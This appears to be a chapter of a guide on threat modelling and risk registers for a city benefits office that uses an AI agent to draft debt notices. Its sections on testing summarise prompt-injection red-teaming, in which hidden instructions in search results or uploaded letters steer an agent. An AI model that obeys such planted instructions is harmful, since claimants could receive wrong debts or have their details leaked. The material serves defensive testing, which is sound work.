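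Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the developers had left the template unfilled. The researchers compared the risks in the remaining cards with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports.

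| Kind of harm | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Harm to society, the economy or the environment | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other risks concerned bias and toxic content (44 per cent) or technical failures and limits (37 per cent). These two groups made up 27 and 24 per cent of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation.

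The figures support a weaker conclusion, because they compare shares of attention and do not show whether anyone had foreseen a particular incident. If a list of 100 risks has four entries on fraud, those four may cover every fraud in the database. Shares also have to add up to 100 per cent, so a developer who writes more about bias will appear to neglect fraud. To measure recall, someone would have to look for an entry that matches each incident, as Shebl and colleagues did in the hospital.

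The incident database also gives a distorted picture of harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 499 incidents, explains why. Journalists are more likely to report sensational or easily understood events, such as faked videos of real people. Harms that build up over months have no single event to report. Companies have little reason to publish problems they find during development, and people who use AI without permission at work tend to hide it.

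The choice of incidents also affects which causes appear most common. Malicious use was the most common cause in that study of 499 generative AI incidents, contributing to 198 of them. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which most of the harm was not malicious.

A benefits office is especially likely to cause harm that never reaches the news. Journalists would report a faked video of the mayor within hours, but not a wrong debt notice that the claimant pays without complaint. The office should use public incidents to add entries to its register, but it should not remove an entry or rate it unlikely just because no newspaper has reported such a case.

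### Estimating the unseen from two lists

The office can also use capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, to estimate how many threats it has missed. This requires two teams that search separately, but no outside stand-in. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must hold many that the first catch missed.

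Both teams in the benefits office get the same description of the system and the same instructions about what to look for. They do not discuss their work until both have finished their lists. A reviewer then removes invalid entries and pairs entries from the two lists that describe the same threat.

Suppose the first team has 30 valid entries, the second has 24, and 12 appear on both lists (invented figures). The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the threats, its 24 entries are 40 per cent of the total, which must be 24 / 0.4 = 60. The general formula is:

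*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists, *m* is the number of shared entries, and *N* is the estimated total. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different threats, so about 18 remain to be found.

A version by Chapman, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses to count links between parts of a mathematical proof, works better when the lists share few entries:

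*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 31 × 25 / 13 − 1 ≈ 59

This leaves about 17 threats unseen. The usual 95 per cent range for the total is about 42 to 75, so anywhere from almost none to 33 could still be missing.

The reviewer's decisions about which threats match can change the estimate just as much. A marked fish can be recognised when it is caught again, but somebody has to judge whether "agent misreads pay period" and "income doubled on notice" are the same threat. The table applies the simple formula to the same two lists after different matching decisions.

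| Reviewer's decision | First list | Second list | Shared | Found | Estimated total | Still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 30 | 24 | 12 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| Two of the pairs are really different threats | 30 | 24 | 10 | 44 | 72 | 28 |
| Three more pairs are really the same threat | 30 | 24 | 15 | 39 | 48 | 9 |
| Six unshared entries on the first list and four on the second are invalid | 24 | 20 | 12 | 32 | 40 | 8 |

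The office should write down its rule for matching entries before anyone sees the lists. A sensible rule is that two entries match if they have the same failure, step and cause. The office could also have a second person do the matching and report both results.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that a threat on the first team's list is no more likely than any other threat to be on the second team's list. In practice, some threats are obvious to everybody and others are obscure.

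Suppose the system has 100 threats, 40 obvious and 60 obscure. Each team finds 60 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones, which makes 24 + 6 = 30 entries. The teams work independently, so on average they share 36 per cent of the obvious threats and 1 per cent of the obscure ones, or 14.4 + 0.6 = 15. The formula gives an estimated total of 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. The teams have found 45 different threats between them and believe 15 remain, but 55 do.

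Both teams found the same threats easy to spot, without copying from each other, and the overlap made their search look more thorough than it was. The problem gets worse if the teams have the same training or start from the same catalogue. In the extreme case, a threat that no team would think of has no effect on the estimate. The two hospital teams could not have discovered omitted doses by comparing their lists, however carefully.

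Teams that think too differently cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If security engineers list attacks and caseworkers list clerical mistakes, they might share only 4 entries, and the formula would give 30 × 24 / 4 = 180. Most of the extra threats would not be real. The office should put both kinds of staff in each team and ask both teams to cover the whole system.

Software engineers have tested the method on inspections, in which several people read a document and look for defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction in this field to 1992. An early study covered 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects, so the researchers could not check the estimates. Later experiments used requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects.

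Briand, El Emam and colleagues report in *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) that no version of capture-recapture was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates, because software work does not fully meet its assumptions.

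Researchers disagree about whether experience can correct the error. Wohlin and colleagues added a factor based on experience and concluded that it improved the estimates. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tested adjusting estimates by the errors in earlier inspections and found limits to this approach, in theory and in the data. A benefits office preparing its first launch has no earlier results on which to base an adjustment.

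Collecting more lists is a better remedy. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the available formulas by whether they allow for differences between testers and between bugs. The two-list formula allows for one team being better than the other but assumes that all threats are equally easy to find. Formulas that allow for some threats being harder to find need more than two lists. The office could collect them with little extra work by having six people write their own lists before they form two teams.

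It is also uncertain how well the inspection results apply to threats. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) argues that testing the method on documents with known defects is not enough, and that it should be tested on mistakes that arise naturally. Threats are vaguer than defects in a document, so they are harder to match. In the example above, the office should therefore record "probably at least 18 unseen". A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, but the office should not rely on a low one to decide when to stop.

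### A second team or a second opinion

A second team makes the estimate possible and also adds entries to the list. In the example, it found 12 threats the first team had missed. The wide spread among the student teams also suggests that relying on a single team is risky.

People seem to produce much less when they comment on a finished list. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, a facilitator listed 34 failure modes and sent them to colleagues for scoring. The colleagues then met, removed two and added four. The first list may have been nearly complete, or people who start from someone else's list may add little to it.

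The hospital study had even less success with comments. Shebl and colleagues sent the finished analysis to 56 other staff, and only three replied, despite three weeks of reminders. One, a consultant, pointed out important omissions, including checks for allergies and records of the patient's age and weight. The benefits office should book a few hours of people's time and have them start from a blank page instead of the finished analysis. The second team should include someone who knows the claimants' side, for the same reasons that an audit should.

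### Past incidents

The office's own files are the best place to look for incidents, as the omitted doses show. The office sent debt notices before it had a model, and its appeals, complaints and refunds show how those notices went wrong. A caseworker could read 50 successful appeals and check whether the register has an entry for each cause. If the teams wrote their lists without having seen these cases, the share of cases the lists cover also gives a rough measure of recall.

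Old files contain nothing about failures that only a language model can cause, so the office also needs incidents from elsewhere. The newest tool for finding them, RiskLens (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), searches 2,034 incidents for those most relevant to a new product. A language model first describes the product and each incident under eight headings, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The software scores each incident by adding a weight for every heading that matches the product's and a weight for similar wording, and shows the five with the highest scores. It then drafts scenarios in which something similar happens to the new product.

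Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a simpler search based only on wording. GPT-4o, a language model, acted as judge and chose the RiskLens suggestion in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2 per cent). The figure was similar for products that the researchers collected later (85.3 per cent). However, RiskLens was trained to rank incidents using ratings from GPT-4o, which gave it an advantage with this judge. Human judgements on 50 pairs matched GPT-4o's 86 per cent of the time, which makes the result more believable.

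In one of the cases that RiskLens lost, the product was a business tool that prompts urgent action. The simpler search found an incident in which a company used AI to deny patients insurance cover for care, while RiskLens found a complaint about ChatGPT training on users' conversations. The judge preferred the insurance case because it also involved automated decisions with serious consequences. RiskLens gives the most weight to the type of technology, but for a benefits office, the closest precedent for a wrongful debt may be an old program with no AI in it. The office should therefore search by decision and by harm as well as by technology.

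Twenty-one people with some experience of AI used RiskLens to revise a plan for assessing a product's risks. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness. The study had no control group, so the improvement may have come from spending more time on the plan. The ratings also do not show how many valid threats the tool added.

### Threats drafted by language models

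In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidate threats to systems in which several agents work together. Their final list has 193 main items. Checking 1,700 candidates at five minutes each would take one person about 142 hours.

Some of the results are specific enough to be useful. In one, an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday to a system that approves requests automatically after two hours without a reply. The benefits office could check at once whether its approval queue has such a rule. The drafting method is also worth copying, because the prompts made the model explain why each threat differed from known threats to single agents. But one certified professional did the initial check of the candidates, and we cannot tell from a list of 193 items how many others the model missed.

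Other systems, such as *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025), work from a diagram. ASTRIDE adds a category for attacks on agents to the six in STRIDE. Three models that can read images examine the diagram separately, and a fourth combines their answers. Using three models resembles using several teams, but all three were trained on the same set of about 1,200 computer-generated examples and are likely to share its gaps. Bandara and colleagues also took their test examples from that set, so a good score would show that the models can reproduce generated answers, which is much easier than finding the threats in a real office.

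An apparently independent study, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), tested eight language models in 52 configurations on threats to 5G phone networks. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. However, the models were sorting threats into STRIDE categories, and a model that chooses the wrong category may still be good at thinking of threats. Stronger models have appeared since the study came out in May.

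No study described here compares a second team, past incidents and a language model on the same system, so the benefits office has to choose by cost and by what each is likely to miss. The two teams should write their lists first, because seeing a language model's draft would give both the same starting point and make the estimate unreliable. The office can then add incidents from its own files and from public databases. It should use the language model last, putting the whole register in the prompt and asking only for missing threats. For each new entry, the office should record the source and the time spent, so it knows which search to repeat after the next change to the system.

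Some threats will remain unlisted whatever the office does, as Microsoft's revision of its own catalogue showed. The office therefore needs some controls that do not depend on foreseeing the cause. It could give one named person the power to stop all deductions within an hour, set money aside for refunds, and phone a random sample of people who have received notices to ask what happened next.

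## Ranking entries, testing them and deciding whether to launch

The benefits office might finish its search with 60 entries in the register and time to deal with only 20 before launch (invented figures), so it has to rank them. Teams that use FMEA usually rank entries by risk priority number. They score each entry from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detectability (how hard it is to notice in time), then multiply the three scores. The worst possible entry gets 1,000.

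### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no fixed meaning. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on a critique by Bowles, point out that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, which leaves 88 per cent of the range from 1 to 1,000 empty. The highest product is 1,000 and the next is 900, so a gap of 100 points may reflect a difference of one point on one scale.

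Very different entries can also get the same score. Nine combinations produce 192, including 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8. The table shows two entries with that score and the payslip error from the register. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Severity × occurrence × detectability | Cost to the city | Worst effect on a claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault leaves valid debts uncollected until the legal deadline passes | 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 | £5 million once in ten years, or £500,000 a year | None |
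| The agent reads every document twice, and the supplier charges for both | 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 | £10,000 every month, or £120,000 a year | None |
| The agent counts two months' pay as one | 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 | £200 to correct each of 24 wrong notices, or £4,800 a year | Loses a home |

The uncollected debts cost the city more than four times as much per year as the double charges, but the two entries have the same rank. The payslip error is the only one of the three that can cause someone to lose their home, but it ranks last because the controls should catch most of the wrong drafts.

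Small disagreements about a score can also reorder the list. Adding one point of severity to each of the tied entries raises the uncollected debts to 216 and the double charges to 256, which puts the double charges well ahead even though they are the cheaper problem. A cut-off makes this worse. In an office that fixes everything above 150, lowering the payslip error's occurrence from 9 to 8 would reduce its score to 144 and take it off the list of problems to fix.

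The individual scores are uncertain too. The hospital teams studied by Shebl and colleagues expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while most of the staff who had reported similar incidents expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been closer to the truth, since staff do not report every incident. But when the scores are multiplied, the result looks precise and no longer shows this kind of disagreement.

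### Matrices, expected loss and severity

A risk matrix, a grid that gives a rating to each combination of likelihood and severity, avoids some of this false precision. In MATRA's three-level version, Van hamme and colleagues define the levels of impact partly by recovery, which is quick at the low level and prolonged or impossible at the high one. They deliberately kept the scales coarse and recorded the rating of every step in an attack, so that others could check their judgements. Caseworkers and engineers can fill in such a grid together in an afternoon.

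But coarse bands can put failures in the wrong order. Suppose the office calls a loss "moderate" if it is between £1,000 and £100,000, and a frequency "moderate" if it is between one and 12 times a year. A failure that costs £90,000 each time and happens ten times a year is moderate on both scales and scores 2 × 2 = 4. One that costs £2,000 each time and happens 20 times a year has a moderate loss but a high frequency, so it scores 2 × 3 = 6. The second failure ranks higher, although it costs £40,000 a year and the first costs £900,000.

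The team calculates expected loss by multiplying how often a failure happens by what it costs each time, and gives a range for both the frequency and the cost.

| Entry (invented figures) | How often | Cost each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncollected debts | Once in 5 to 30 years | £2 million to £10 million | £67,000 to £2 million |
| Double charges | 10 to 14 times a year | £8,000 to £12,000 | £80,000 to £168,000 |

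The ranges overlap, so the office cannot be sure which problem costs more. An hour with the city's lawyers about the deadline for collecting debts could narrow the first range a lot, while more work on the second would change little. Averages also don't show how large the loss could be in a single bad year. An office with £1 million in reserve can pay £120,000 every year but not £5 million at once.

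According to Bowles, people generally cannot compare two risk priority numbers without costs that relate a point on one scale to a point on another. Expected loss supplies those costs when the harm is money. It works badly for an eviction, because the office would have to put a price on losing a home, and large enough savings on postage would outweigh any price it chose. The office's own costs are an even worse guide, because the payslip error costs the office only £4,800 a year.

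A severity-first rule deals with this by sorting entries into classes by severity before anyone considers frequency. In the benefits office, the top class could hold entries that can leave a claimant without a home, food or safety. The middle class could hold other harms to claimants, such as a lost refund or a leaked file, and the bottom class could hold entries where only the city loses money. The team would order the first two classes by the number of people affected each month, and the bottom class by expected loss.

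An imaginative team could use this rule to connect almost any fault to an eviction. The top class would then contain nearly everything, like MATRA's "high" rating for impact, and wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix first. To prevent this, the office could require a written chain of events for each entry in the top class, with a reason to believe each step. It should also let staff make very quick fixes, such as a five-minute correction, before the top class is finished.

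On balance, the best method for a public office is to sort entries into severity classes and rank those in the bottom class by expected loss. A matrix is good enough for a first session. The risk priority number adds little, and an office whose rules require it should at least show the three scores beside their product.

### Considering risk before listing threats

Teams can also rank assets before they look for threats, whereas ordinary STRIDE leaves ranking until the end. eSTRIDE, which Tuma tested at two automotive organisations, starts with the assets that matter most and what has to stay true of each. Analysts then trace those assets through the diagram and look only for threats to the most important ones.

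Tuma describes the first case, a phone app that updates vehicle software. Three people used STRIDE and four used eSTRIDE, one of them a trainee. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours for the analysis.

| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 |
| Total correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| Entries with too little detail to judge | 15 | 0 |

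The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. It did not find them any sooner, because it spent most of the first day on the diagram. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early. Some of its entries were vague, such as "the phone can be hacked", with no account of how. The eSTRIDE team discussed many of the same ideas, but worked out an attack for each and dropped the ones that looked infeasible.

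One team per method is very little evidence, and the eSTRIDE team had an extra person, so differences between the people could explain the result. Tuma reported a similar result after adding the second organisation, so luck is a less likely explanation.

Ranking early is also risky because the team may never look for threats to an asset it left off its list. The benefits office could start with "the sum on the notice is correct" and follow that sum from the employer's wage report at F2 to the deduction at F12. It would quickly find the payslip error but miss the claimant whose new address reaches a violent former partner. The office should therefore use this method for its first session and still complete the broader searches.

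### Turning an entry into a test

A rank is only an opinion about a design. To find out whether a control works, the team has to turn the entry into a test with a pass mark. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful format in which each test specifies where the harmful input enters the system, where the testers look for its effects, what the attacker wants, and how to score the result. The format also works for accidents.

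| | Payslip error | Hidden instruction in a letter |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers put in | 50 drafts that count two months' pay as one, mixed with ordinary drafts | 40 instructions with different wordings and aims, each tried five times |
| Where it enters | F9, before the software checks for pay-period dates | F6, where the agent reads the claimant's files |
| Where they look | The date check and the caseworker's decision | The agent's notes, the draft and the approved notice |
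| What counts as a failure | The caseworker approves the draft | The sum changes, or another person's details appear |
| Pass mark | Software and staff stop at least 45 of the 50 | No failure reaches an approved notice |

The pass mark of 45 out of 50 is based on the register, where the team assumed that the controls would stop 80 per cent of such errors. Stopping 40 would match that estimate, but the true rate could still be below 70 per cent. A score of 45 is good evidence that the controls do better than the team assumed, because if the true rate were 80 per cent, they would stop 45 or more only about one time in 20.

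The caseworkers should know that supervisors sometimes plant drafts, but not which ones. They should also have their normal workload, because people who check five drafts an hour carefully may not be as careful with twenty. A supervisor removes the planted drafts before they can reach a claimant.

The letters need a stricter pass mark because an attacker who finds one wording that works will use it again. Even a success rate of 1 in 200, which would be reassuring for an accident, means that the testers have found a method of attack.

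The team should write down the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, with the launch a week away, they may accept a score that falls short, such as 42 out of 50.

### How many trials are enough

A system can pass a test without a single failure and still fail often enough in use to do a lot of harm. Suppose a step goes wrong in 1 per cent of claims. The chance that one trial shows no failure is 0.99, and the chance that 300 independent trials show none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the system would pass a 300-trial test about one time in 20. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but they do not rule out lower rates. As a shortcut, the highest rate still plausible at that confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials.

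| Trials without a failure | The true rate may still be | Cases a month among 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 14,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The last column applies to steps the software carries out for every claim, such as filing wage reports. The office sends only 2,000 notices a month, so a 1 per cent error rate in drafting would affect 20 people.

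If a failure occurs, the team needs more trials to support the same conclusion. To show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, it needs 473 trials if one fails or 628 if two fail. It has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because a team that adds trials until the result looks good will pass a bad system too often.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble the real work. The office should draw them at random from old claims and include the awkward ones. Even with no failures overall, the trials may be weak evidence about a small group of claims. If only 15 of the 300 claims have handwritten payslips, the failure rate for handwritten payslips could still be 18 per cent.

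Large tests take little staff time when software can compare each result with a known answer, but if a caseworker needs 20 minutes to check each one, 3,000 trials take 1,000 hours. For very severe harms, changing the design so that the failure cannot happen is usually better than trying to prove by testing that it is rare. For example, once ordinary software calculates the debt, the office can test it against thousands of worked examples.

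### 2,310 attacks on a research assistant

Ghosh and colleagues, from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, tested a working NVIDIA agent that searches documents and the web and writes research reports. They defined 22 threats, prepared 21 attacks for each, and ran every attack five times because the agent can respond differently to the same attack. In each of the 2,310 runs, they scored the attack's effect at three points in the agent's work, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete success.

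The testers put hidden instructions directly into the text that the search tools returned. If they had planted a poisoned document instead and the attack had failed, they would not have known whether the agent had resisted the instructions or the search had never found the document. The benefits office has the same problem with uploaded letters, so its test should begin at F6. The office should also send a few letters through the public upload page to test the whole route.

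Nineteen of the 22 threats succeeded at least once. Some had low average scores, so a test with few runs could easily have missed them. Attacks hidden in search results weakened as the agent revised its report, and their average score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Harmful requests from the user did not weaken, and their average score went from 0.42 to 0.44. An extra drafting step might therefore protect the benefits office against some doctored letters, but not against a caseworker who asks the agent to do something wrong.

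The researchers then added a rule to the agent's instructions that forbade links and off-topic text. The average score for the attacks the rule targeted fell by about half, but each of those threats still succeeded completely at least once. An office that looked only at averages would record the control as effective, even though an attacker could still succeed by using a version that worked.

The scoring had errors too. A language model judged many of the results, and on a sample of 99 it gave exactly the same score as a person 76.8 per cent of the time. It scored the attack lower than the person did in 14.1 per cent of cases and higher in 9.1 per cent. Such errors matter most when a test reports no failures. If a judge misses half of all failures, 300 trials without a reported failure rule out only failure rates above 2 per cent, not 1 per cent. The office should have a person recheck a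 sample of the passes.

Three threats never fully succeeded in 105 runs each, but this is weak evidence of safety because the runs repeated the same 21 attacks five times, and a new attack might work. The evaluation also covered only one product, which used a 2025 model and read-only tools. It did not test accidents or measure whether the extra rule made the reports less useful. Its rates do not apply to the benefits office, but the office can still use its method, including repeating each attack and recording the worst result as well as the average.

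### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model, Smart Check, after a live trial. This is the best-documented launch decision about a system like the benefits office's. City staff started designing Smart Check in 2019. They wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more real errors, and they projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center. They also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

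The city checked the model extensively before the pilot. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. After staff reweighted these to reduce the bias by nationality, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in an internal test. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, lists assessments of data protection and human rights among the preparations. According to the entry, when the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the final decision.

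*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch article on legal protection against risk profiling, adds that staff worked through a six-question checklist so that they would not simply confirm the model's flag. The application form told people about the model and let them opt out, but nobody did. The city went ahead despite the Participation Council's objections.

The pilot ran between spring and late summer of 2023, though sources differ on the exact months. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26 per cent. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was probably too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have corrected that by raising the threshold. The new bias, against women and Dutch nationals, was harder to explain.

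Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The journalists found hardly any improvement over caseworkers, but according to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Any such comparison calls for caution because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city no longer had caseworkers' decisions on the same applications. According to Pulitzer Center, however, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Either way, the public evidence does not show a clear improvement.

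The city called its analysis of bias inconclusive, which is plausible given the size of the pilot. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the men (both figures are invented). Lighthouse Reports found that the rate was 22 per cent higher for women, which would mean about 116 wrongly flagged women and 95 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, the city would have needed about 5,200 applications, more than three times as many as it had.

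In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the project, recommended stopping it. De Zwart argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

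Stopping the pilot was reasonable, but the stated reason set an impossible standard. As Çapkurt points out, nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much bias is acceptable. The manual process the city returned to would have failed the same test. De Zwart makes a stronger argument by weighing the risk against a benefit that the pilot had not clearly shown.

The benefits office can avoid Amsterdam's difficulty by setting three numbers before its pilot: the largest acceptable gap between groups, the number of claims needed to detect that gap, and the improvement over caseworkers that would justify the system. It should begin by scoring live claims without acting on the scores, while caseworkers handle the claims as usual. This keeps the comparison between the model and caseworkers fair and prevents the model's mistakes from harming claimants.

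### What to do about each entry

Once the test results are in, someone has to choose one of five decisions for each entry. The figures in the table are invented.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | The team can remove the cause before launch | The software suspends a debt as soon as an objection arrives |
| Restrict | The cause remains, but the office can limit what it affects | The agent drafts notices only for claimants with one employer |
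| Monitor | The remaining harm is small, reversible and easy to see | The office stops the agent if claimants win more than four appeals a month |
| Accept | More controls would cost more than the harm they prevent | The office tolerates double charges of up to £1,000 a month |
| Do not launch | A severe harm remains, and no tested control prevents it | Software and staff stop only 30 of the 50 planted payslip errors |

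Restricting is often the best choice when the likelihood is unknown, as it is for misconduct by the agent, because the office can limit the agent's permissions without calculating an expected loss.

Monitoring requires a threshold that triggers action and a person who acts on it. The threshold has to allow for harm the office does not see. If only one wrong notice in five leads to a successful appeal, as in the office's earlier example, four successful appeals suggest about 20 wrong notices. Monitoring is also a poor safeguard against eviction, because someone has already lost a home by the time the figure rises.

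Residual risks should be accepted in writing, and the office should treat an unsigned entry as refused. The signer should have the authority to stop the launch and be answerable for the harm. That excludes the engineers who built the system and the manager whose main task is to meet the launch date. The head of benefits could accept a risk of wasted money within the office's budget, but a risk that claimants will lose their homes should go to the elected officials who answer to those claimants. In Amsterdam, the project's manager wanted to continue and an elected official decided to stop, which gives some support for separating the two roles.

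Each acceptance should state the expected number of people harmed, the reason for tolerating that harm, and an expiry date. For example, "two wrong notices a month, until 30 June" is better than "low residual risk" because a later reader can check it.

### What should block a launch

The office should agree on its blocking conditions while the launch is still months away. For a system that can take money from people, these would be sensible:

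- An entry in the top severity class has no control that has passed its test.
- The office cannot stop all deductions within an hour, or cannot refund a wrongly collected debt promptly.
- The gap in wrong flags between groups exceeds the limit, or the test was too small to detect such a gap.
- The system does no better than caseworkers on the same claims.
- The person with authority has not signed for a remaining risk.

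If a condition for launch isn't met, the office can still consider a smaller launch. It might begin with 100 notices a month in one district, where caseworkers calculate every debt themselves before they see the agent's draft. If the payslip test failed only for claimants with several employers, the office could exclude their claims. A smaller launch does not solve the problem if the harm is just as severe for the people still included.

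Delaying a launch can also cause harm. If the current process sends 150 wrong notices a month and the new one would send 100 (invented figures), each month of delay means 50 more wrong notices. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant whom Pulitzer Center interviewed, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. That is a fair question for an office that has never measured its caseworkers' errors. But it supports a launch only if the office has compared the system's errors with its caseworkers' errors, and the system's are no more severe and do not fall mainly on one group. An office that decides not to launch should still use what it learned to correct the manual process.

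## Who owns the list and what the law requires

A launch decision is based on the register as it stood that day. Six months later, the supplier may have replaced the language model, and the manager who promised a fix may have changed jobs. The office therefore has to decide who is responsible for each entry and what will prompt them to review it.

### One owner for each entry

An entry's owner should be the person with the most power over the control. In the payslip entry, the manager of the debt-notice team can make caseworkers confirm the dates but cannot write the software that blocks undated drafts. The manager still owns the entry, and an engineer is responsible for building the software. If both owned the entry, each could wait for the other to act.

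Each hazard needs an owner too. Wrongful debts can come from intake, drafting, approval or collection. If the office sends twice as many notices, the number of wrong ones can double even though the four managers each keep their own error rate steady. The head of benefits should therefore own that hazard and track the total number of wrong notices. When the model's supplier causes the problem, the owner should still be someone in the office, because the supplier does not answer to claimants.

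Someone outside the product team, such as the city's internal auditor, should close each entry, rather than its owner. When the engineer reports that the block on undated drafts is finished, the auditor should put an undated draft into a test copy of the system before changing the status. Whoever signs to accept the residual risk then knows that someone other than the owner has seen the control work.

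### What reopens an entry

Most changes that make an entry out of date start in another department, so whoever keeps the register needs a way to hear about them.

| Event | What the office checks again | How the keeper hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the language model | The tests with planted payslip errors and hidden instructions | The contract requires notice, and the software logs the model version |
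| The agent gets a tool for looking up employers' records | The worst result of one mistaken use | Engineers need an entry number before they can grant a permission |
| The scoring model starts to use tax records | Wrong flags by group | The data protection officer approves each new source |
| Students become eligible for the benefit | The share of flags that are right | The policy team reports every change in eligibility |
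| A monitored figure passes its limit | Every entry linked to that figure | The software sends a message to the keeper and the owner |

A new group of claimants is easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. Suppose 10,000 students join and only 0.5 per cent of them are overpaid, compared with 2 per cent of existing claimants (invented figures). If the model still catches 90 per cent of overpayments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other claims, it will flag 45 students correctly and about 498 wrongly. Only 8 per cent of the flags on students will be correct, compared with 27 per cent for existing claimants.

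Automatic monitoring will miss some problems, so caseworkers and welfare advisers need a simple way to report them to the keeper, who links each report to an entry or writes a new one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. The share could be higher in a benefits office, because a wrong debt notice produces no error message.

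The keeper should date each change and keep the old wording. Sidhu and colleagues include registers of accepted risks, safeguards and approvals among the records that help investigators understand an incident. If the register shows only its latest version, investigators cannot use it to learn what the office believed on launch day.

### Where the work stalls

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations, in sectors including finance, transport and government. The development team usually does the threat modelling with a product owner and an architect, and a security team member leads the session. Managers mostly see only the results. Incident responders rarely attend, although two participants thought they would be especially useful because they know which attacks actually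 happen.

Most teams use STRIDE loosely and stop when they have covered the diagram or can't think of new threats. Running out of ideas is a poor reason to stop, because the student teams in earlier experiments knew little about what they had missed.

The main difficulty comes after the session. The security team pursued some severe problems, but follow-up on the rest depended on the development team and the product owner's priorities. Participants agreed that a threat model needs regular review, but most teams made one and seldom returned to it. Security staff were often busy with a backlog of systems already in use, where some design faults were hard or impossible to fix. Managers could not always interpret the reports. One participant worried less about inconsistent diagrams than about teams assuming another team would deal with a problem.

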